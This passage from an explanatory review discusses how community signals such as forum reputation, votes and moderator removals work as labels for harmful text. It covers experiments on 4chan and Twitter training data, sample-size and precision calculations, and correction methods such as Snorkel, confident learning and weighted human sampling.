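The effect also depended on the method. Fine-tuning on preferences reduced the ToxiGen score to 27.45 with 10% 4chan data and to 38.86 without it. Fine-tuning on good answers produced a smaller difference, reducing the score to 37.62 with the 4chan data and 39.27 without it. Under strong steering, the 4chan model failed on 38.5% of 200 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and the C4 model failed on 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

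### Was it the toxicity?

Li and colleagues describe 4chan as "(almost) completely toxic" but didn't have anyone read a sample of posts to check. The coders cited earlier found 24.0% of comments on /pol/ hateful. If the training posts had the same share, the training data with 10% 4chan contained about 2.4% hateful text from the board. Toxicity also includes ordinary rudeness, so the toxic share was probably higher. But the best result came at 10% 4chan, not 10% toxic text, so developers who added 10% toxic text might well overshoot.

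This mistake doesn't change the main result, which doesn't depend on the label. Perspective scored the models' outputs without information about their training data, and the amount of C4 stayed the same. In this experiment, adding 4chan posts did make the model easier to detoxify.

However, toxicity may not have caused the improvement, because posts on /pol/ also differ from C4 in subject and style. Many discuss ethnic and religious groups, and C4 may contain too little about such groups because its makers removed pages containing words on a blocklist. Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of filtering disproportionately excludes writing by and about minorities. Harmless 4chan posts about these groups might have helped the model distinguish discussion of them from abuse. This could also explain why the benefit was larger on ToxiGen, whose toxic texts are about demographic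 groups.

To find the cause, researchers could train four versions on the same amount of C4, each with an equal amount of a different kind of added text:

| Added text | Prediction if toxicity is the cause | Prediction if 4chan's topics and style are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic 4chan posts | Easier to detoxify | Easier to detoxify |
| Harmless 4chan posts | No improvement | Easier to detoxify |
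| Toxic text from elsewhere | Easier to detoxify | No improvement |
| Harmless text from elsewhere | No improvement | No improvement |

If only toxic 4chan posts helped, the combination of source and toxicity would matter. The posts would have to be labelled by their content, for example by a language model whose judgments people had checked on a sample. There should be enough text, since the largest version used about 5.6 billion tokens from 4chan. If 24% of those are hateful, that is 1.3 billion tokens, more than enough for a version with 5% 4chan text. Fine-tuning on preferences already worked noticeably better at 5% than at 0%, so the comparison could detect an effect of that size.

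In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) identified harmful training text by its effect on a model instead of its source. They estimated how much each document in a sample of OpenWebText contributed to the model's toxic output, then removed the worst documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

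Targeting individual tokens was more successful. Training the model to make the most harmful 2% of tokens less likely reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training. One reason tokens worked better is that a long document can be mostly harmless even if part of it is toxic, as can a hateful forum.

### When popularity marks a post as junk

Dolma's makers treated votes as a sign of quality, but popularity can also be used as a sign of junk. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on posts from Twitter (now X) to test whether junk would damage them.

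The researchers defined junk in two ways. The engagement measure counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the content measure, GPT-4o mini classified posts as junk if they had superficial subjects, such as conspiracy theories, or used attention-seeking tricks such as clickbait. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time.

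The table shows results for one model, Llama 3 8B. In the science test, the model answers school-level questions step by step. In the long-text test, it has to find and combine information. The risk score measures how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so lower is better.

| Test | Original model | Engagement: comparison posts | Engagement: junk | Content: comparison posts | Content: junk |
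|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Junk did more damage when it was defined by engagement than by content. With the content measure, replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts was enough to restore the science score. Training on the better posts raised risk almost as much as training on junk, so the increase probably came from training on tweets of any kind.

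This doesn't mean that engagement is the better way to recognise junk. The engagement measure compared extremes, with junk from the most popular 3% of posts and comparison posts from the longest 1%. The content measure divided posts into two broad classes, and labelling errors would have made those classes more alike. The broad classes and the errors would both tend to make the content measure's effects look smaller.

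Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Popular posts lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with posts that had no engagement, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 compared with long ones. Length had the larger effect on risk, which rose by 28.6 points with short posts and 6.4 with popular ones. Popularity therefore reflects something about a post that length does not. The model isn't given the number of likes, so the cause must be something in the text of popular posts, such as their subjects or style.

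These results don't directly contradict Dolma's rule. Dolma includes Reddit comments only if they have at least 500 characters, which would exclude most of the junk tweets, and its minimum score of 3 is far below 500 likes. The Twitter experiment also used only about 1.2 million tokens of each kind, on models that had already finished pretraining. Testing Dolma's rule would require training otherwise identical models on Reddit comments of similar length but different scores.

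## How can community labels be checked and corrected?

Checking whether a community label identifies harm mostly involves reading the labelled text. This takes much less effort than testing whether a vote cut-off improves a language model, which requires training several models and comparing them. The reading should come first, because the results of other checks are hard to interpret without knowing how many labels are wrong.

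### Read a random sample from every source

Annotators judge random texts from each forum or publisher, or from the removed and the kept comments, against a written definition of harm. The number of texts they need, *n*, depends on the harmful share *p* and on the margin of error *m* that the researcher will accept. At 95% confidence it is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If 24% of a forum's comments are harmful, estimating that share to within five percentage points requires reading about 280 comments (3.84 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 0.05²). This number is almost the same for any large forum. Saleem and colleagues could have checked their label for the 1.6 million comments from FatPeopleHate by reading about 280 of them, or 385 if they had no idea what share to expect.

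Texts that the label treats as harmless need a larger sample. If 1% of them are harmful, a margin of error of five percentage points is too wide to be useful. A margin of half a point requires about 1,500 texts, and matching the relative precision of the forum estimate requires about 8,800. Annotators who read only 280 would have a 6% chance of finding nothing harmful, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.1%. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users, of which 0.16% were hateful. That is about 48 tweets, so the true share could be from roughly 0.11% to 0.21%.

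A 1% error rate among the harmless labels does little damage in training, but it can make an estimate of recall badly wrong. At that rate, a million comments labelled harmless would include 10,000 harmful ones. A hateful forum with 40,000 comments, 24% of them harmful, would contain slightly fewer, at 9,600.

Annotators should not know which forum a text came from, because the forum's reputation may influence their labels. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave its labelling models neither the forum's name nor the surrounding conversation. But annotators of the Contextual Abuse Dataset often needed earlier comments to recognise abuse, so the best compromise is probably to hide the forum's name and show the earlier comments.

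Annotators can estimate how many labels are wrong by reading a sample of the labelled text. This won't reveal mistakes that all the annotators share, and it doesn't show what a classifier trained on the labels would learn.

### Add harmless texts on the same topic

In the earlier example of a forum devoted to contempt for fat people, a program that flagged every mention of weight matched 89% of the source labels, while a perfect harm detector matched 61.5%. If the researcher replaced the background with 50,000 comments from a support community for people losing weight, of which 40,000 mention weight and 1% are harmful, the program would match only 50% of the labels, no better than guessing. The perfect harm detector would still match 61.5%, so training would now reward a model for recognising harm.

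A classifier could still use differences in style between the two forums as a shortcut, and annotators have to read a sample from the support community too. The change can also reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere, as Yoder and colleagues found when they added anti-racist texts to their training data.

### Look for shortcuts

The next check is to train a simple classifier on everything except the text, such as the date, the length and the section of the site. If this classifier predicts the community label almost as well as a model trained on the text, the text model's high score is weak evidence that it has learned about harm. Verma's audit of the ISOT news corpus found an extreme case in which a classifier could get a perfect score from the subject field alone.

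If a classifier can predict the labels without seeing the text, the dataset isn't always flawed, because new accounts, for example, may really post more abuse. If it predicts them poorly, the dataset may still be flawed, because the wording can reveal the source. A source-disjoint split, which tests a model on sources absent from its training data, catches models that have memorised their sources. Researchers should repeat this test with different sources held out, since the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' news classifier varied widely with the choice of outlets.

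This split misses any shortcut that the training and test sources share, so it's worth holding out whole topics too, as Saleem and colleagues did. Even then, an answer counts as right only if it matches the community label.

### Test at the rate of harm on the real site

The final check uses texts labelled by annotators, with harmful and harmless texts in the same proportions as where the classifier will be used. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of harmful comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

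| | Balanced test | Site where 1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless comments | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmful comments flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 50 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 94% | 14% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but on the site six out of seven flags are false alarms. For half its flags to be correct without missing more harmful comments, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of harmless ones.

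A researcher could calculate the second column from a balanced test if the test's harmless comments resemble those on the site, but they often don't. The detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested had an average precision (a measure of ranking) of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. The score fell partly because only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and a random ranking's average precision is about equal to the share of hateful texts. But the detectors also confused rudeness with hatred. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful.

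The Nigerian data show that testing a model on held-out posts from its own dataset can overstate how well it works on other text. A model trained on American English posts from Twitter and Gab had an average precision of 84.2% on held-out posts from the same dataset but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. A model trained on Nigerian tweets did better, but its average precision still fell from 82.3% on held-out tweets to 29.7% on random ones.

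Measuring recall precisely with a random test set also takes a lot of labelling. If the set contains only 48 hateful tweets, a detector that catches half of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

### Combine several weak signals

If the checks show that the labels are poor, the researcher can try to correct for the errors by using error rates from the hand-labelled samples in the corrected loss described earlier. This correction fails when the errors depend on the text.

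Researchers can also combine a community label with other signals that are easy to collect. Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) is a system in which users write small programs that each label a text or abstain. It estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree, without any true labels.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose that three signals make independent errors, and that each is as accurate on harmful texts as on harmless ones. If two of them have accuracies α₁ and α₂, they agree on this share of texts:

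[1 + (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)] / 2

Three signals form three pairs, and the agreement rate of each pair gives one equation, which is enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of texts, and the signals are better than guessing, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Snorkel can then give the more accurate signals more weight.

On six tasks, including finding married couples in news articles and abnormalities in X-rays, models trained on the weighted labels scored 5.81% higher on average than models trained on an unweighted average of the signals. On the married couples task, the model trained on weighted labels had an F1 of 54.2, equal to that of a model trained on hand labels. None of the six tasks involved harmful language.

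The method fails when signals make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten signals. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that treats all ten as independent rates the first five as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate.

Community labels could easily share the same mistake. A forum's reputation, a word list drawn from its comments and a classifier trained on those comments might all mark a harmless remark about calories as harmful. Snorkel can look for signals that agree suspiciously often and adjust for this, but that is unlikely to help if every available signal depends on the topic rather than on whether the text is harmful.

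Researchers also disagree about how much weak labels add once some correct labels are available. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested several training methods on eight language datasets. Without correct labels for choosing the model's settings, none of the methods clearly beat the weak labels themselves. With more than about ten correct labels per class, training on those labels alone was usually better. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replied that the datasets were too easy. On two harder tasks, sorting bank queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31, it took more than 1,000 correct labels to match weak supervision.

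Detecting harm has something in common with both sets of tasks. It usually has only two classes, like several of the easy tasks, but one class is rare. If 1% of comments are harmful, finding ten examples per class means reading about 1,000 comments chosen at random. In a test on unfair contract terms, where over 90% of sentences belonged to one class, Zhang and colleagues found that weak labels still helped after they had used all 200 of their correct labels.

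### Filter out suspected errors

A researcher can try to remove the wrong labels instead of adding signals. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) train a model on the noisy labels and use it to score texts it wasn't trained on. For each class, they average the model's confidence in that class over the texts labelled with it. They count a text as mislabelled if the model's confidence in another class reaches that class's average.

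On a set of small photographs with 40% of the labels deliberately changed, the method found 84% to 91% of the errors. Removing them raised a classifier's accuracy from about 60% to 87%. But the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, and the researchers had changed the labels in a way that guaranteed this.

The weight example, with its original background, shows what can happen otherwise. With an ideal source model, the average confidence is about 0.84 for both classes. The filter removes 8,000 harmless forum comments on other topics because they look like background comments. It also removes all 1,000 background comments about weight, 990 of them harmless, because they look like forum comments. But it keeps the forum's 30,000 harmless comments about weight, which are still labelled harmful.

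Of the comments the filter removes, 89% are mislabelled, but it finds only 21% of the wrong labels. It also deletes the only evidence in the data that a comment about weight can be harmless. After filtering, flagging every mention of weight would match 98% of the remaining labels, up from 89%.

Naturally occurring errors are also harder to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared confident learning with a review of 40,000 scanned pages, each labelled by document type. The review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and with its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

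Northcutt and colleagues also tried the method on Amazon reviews, using the customer's star rating as the label. Most of the suspected errors they looked at were plausible, but the method did poorly on sarcasm. It flagged one star as too low for a review that read "So this is what today's music has become?" A filter for hate speech labels could make the same mistake with a sarcastic insult and remove a correct label.

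### Add a few clean labels

A third correction method trains a model on the noisy labels first, then finishes training on a small set of good ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested this on Civil Comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They kept the annotators' labels for 46,232 comments and used labels generated by other models for 878,620 more.

| Training | AUC |
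|---|---|
| Clean labels only | about 0.942 |
| All labels, treated alike | about 0.942 |
| All labels, with separate outputs for clean and noisy ones | 0.947 |
| All labels, then clean labels again | 0.949 |

Adding nineteen times as many noisy labels as clean ones did not improve the score when the model treated both kinds alike, and improved it by less than 0.01 when the model finished training on the clean labels. After that final stage, correcting the loss for estimated error rates made almost no difference.

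The effect on fairness was smaller still. Nanda and colleagues compared non-toxic comments that mentioned one of 13 identity groups with non-toxic comments that didn't. A fair model would score the comment that mentioned the group as more toxic half the time. Every model did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, and the model trained only on clean labels was the fairest by a small margin. The models whose training ended on clean labels were the most accurate within each group, but they were also the most accurate overall, so this doesn't show that they were less biased.

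The noisy labels were much better than most community labels. They matched the annotators' labels 95% of the time, and raising this to 95.5% cut the benefit of the final stage from 0.006 to 0.001. Because the result is so sensitive to small changes, we can infer little from it about a forum where three quarters of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Yoder and colleagues' results are more relevant. They found that adding annotated texts to source labels improved performance on three of four test sets.

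### Do free labels still save much?

A language model can now apply a written definition to every comment, which community labelling does not do. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts on X in Japan that try to provoke anger, uses a common design. A language model labels the training data, people check a sample, and a smaller classifier trained on that data classifies the remaining posts.

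Yue compared seven language models with the majority of crowd raters on Civil Comments. In the table, each model flags the same number of comments as the crowd called toxic. The last column shows each model's false alarm rate on comments with four or more uses of "you" or related words, divided by its rate on comments with none.

| Labeller | Kappa | False alarms on "you", relative to none |
|---|---|---|
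| One human rater | 0.43 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 times |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 5.0 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 times |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 4.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 3.3 times |

No model agreed with the majority as closely as a single rater did, though none was among the strongest available in 2026. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

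This bias can reverse a study's conclusion. Replies deep in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while the raters' labels showed it falling by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the gap. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, giving it more time to reason, and showing it the previous comment each widened the gap. Of four prompts, the one whose labels best matched the raters' also widened the gap.

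The standard correction for error rates also made the result worse. It divides the trend by the difference between the share of toxic comments that Haiku flags and the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, which is about 0.46. This would be right if Haiku's errors were spread evenly through the threads. Because they weren't, the correction increased the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

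The same data include the platform's own decisions, so a community label can be compared directly with the model's. Among comments that the raters' majority considered non-toxic, the platform rejected 4.4%, while Haiku, using its own judgment of what was toxic, flagged about 19%. Both shares rose with depth, the platform's by 0.25 points per level and Haiku's by 1.02. Removal labels were clearly better than the model's at avoiding false alarms, but this comparison doesn't show which of the two catches more toxic comments.

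Other studies compare models with moderators. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites a test on nine subreddits in which a model given the rules recognised 92% of acceptable posts but only 43% of those that broke a rule. That model is old, and the moderators may also have been enforcing unwritten rules.

Combining labels from several models doesn't necessarily help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a study that labelled media bias by a majority vote of three models, and classifiers trained on those labels matched ones trained on human labels. But all seven models in Yue's study had the same weakness with the word "you", so a majority vote among them would probably have it too, for the same reason that agreement can mislead Snorkel.

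Free community labels save less money than they used to, because a model can now label text cheaply using any definition of harm. Both kinds of label need to be checked against a human-labelled sample, which is now likely to be the main expense. Community labels are still worth collecting when they reflect information missing from the text, such as a moderator's knowledge of a running feud or a private joke.

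### Use the source to choose what to read

A forum's reputation can also help annotators find more harmful comments for the same amount of reading. Suppose a site has a million comments, 20,000 of them in forums with a bad reputation. Annotators read 1,000 random comments from those forums and 1,000 from the rest, and find 240 harmful comments in the first group and 10 in the second. A random sample of 2,000 comments from the whole site would have contained only about 29 harmful ones.

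The harmful share of the sample, 250 in 2,000 or 12.5%, is far above the site's. To correct it, the researcher weights each comment by one divided by its chance of selection. A comment from the suspect forums had a 1 in 20 chance, so it stands for 20 comments, and one from elsewhere stands for 980:

240 × 20 + 10 × 980 = 14,600 harmful comments, or 1.46%

Two thirds of the harmful comments are outside the suspect forums. The same weights apply when testing a classifier. If it catches 168 of the 240 harmful comments sampled from the suspect forums and 4 of the 10 sampled from elsewhere, its recall is 69% in the sample but an estimated 50% across the site.

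The best way to divide the reading depends on its purpose. The equal split finds many harmful examples for training, but its estimate of prevalence has a margin of error of about 0.61 percentage points, worse than the 0.53 of a simple random sample of the same size. Reading about 160 comments from the suspect forums and 1,840 from the rest would reduce the margin to about 0.46, because most of the uncertainty is about comments from the other forums.

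Weighting works only if every text had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *ToxiREX* (2026) screened Reddit discussions with GPT-4o and kept only the roughly 10% that the model classified as toxic. This saves a lot of reading, but weighting can't account for harm in the discussions that the screening excluded. Reading a few hundred random discussions from the other 90% would fix this.

Keyword searches miss even more hateful text. In the random sample for *NaijaHate*, about 94% of the hateful tweets contained none of the researchers' 134 keywords for hate or targeted groups. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the tweets they had already labelled, and had annotators read 100 of the tweets it rated most likely to be hateful. The team repeated this 25 times. About a quarter of the tweets found this way were hateful, and most of those contained no keyword. A researcher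 could similarly train a model on a forum's comments and use it to search for harmful text outside the forum.

In Yue's method, a model first predicts each comment's chance of being toxic. Annotators then read a weighted sample that favours comments with uncertain predictions and a large influence on the result. Each comment they read corrects the total by their judgment (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) minus the prediction, all divided by the comment's chance of selection. If the prediction is 0.2 and the chance of selection is 1 in 50, a toxic comment adds 40 and a non-toxic one subtracts 10.

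If 20% of such comments really are toxic, these corrections cancel out on average. If the predictions are too high or too low, the corrections offset the error. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The predictions could also come from a community label. About 1,000 human labels chosen this way were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity that Haiku's labels had shown.
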